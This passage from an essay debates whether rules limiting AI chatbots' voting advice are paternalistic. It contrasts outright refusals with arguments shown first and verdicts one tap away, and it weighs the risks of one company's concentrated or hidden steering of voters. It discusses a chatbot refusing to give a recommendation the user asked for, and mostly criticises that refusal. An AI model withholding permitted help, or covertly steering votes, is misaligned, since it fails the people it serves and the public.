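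Critics can fairly call some of these remedies paternalistic, because they override what a person wants for that person's own good. An adult may ask a union, a priest or a well-informed cousin how to vote and do as they say, and few people think the cousin should withhold the answer until the voter has reflected. Deference can also be reasonable. Someone with two jobs and 14 propositions to decide may know that a trusted adviser will choose better than they would after an hour of tired reading. If the adviser refuses, that voter may guess, copy a mailer or leave the question blank. Velez similarly notes in The Philadelphia Inquirer that most voters were never going to spend hours on research.

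Defenders of the remedies can reply that votes affect other people, and that a mistake shared by millions of voters can change who governs. Limiting how far one company's verdict spreads is then more like limiting pollution than making people do what is good for them. A cousin's advice also affects other people, but a cousin advises only one family. This reply justifies measures against concentration and hidden steering, such as audits, disclosure and a wider spread of models. It is a much weaker justification for making each voter reason harder, because a voter who defers to an obscure adviser with few followers poses almost no risk to anyone else.

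The charge of paternalism also depends on how hard it is to get the verdict. It is strong against an outright refusal, especially one the law imposes on every chatbot, but weak when the arguments come first and the recommendation is one tap away, since the voter can skip the arguments and loses only a few seconds. Voters could also choose the restriction themselves. Someone who wants to think the ballot through in October could set the chatbot to ask questions and give no verdicts until Election Day, and the company would then be carrying out the voter's wishes.
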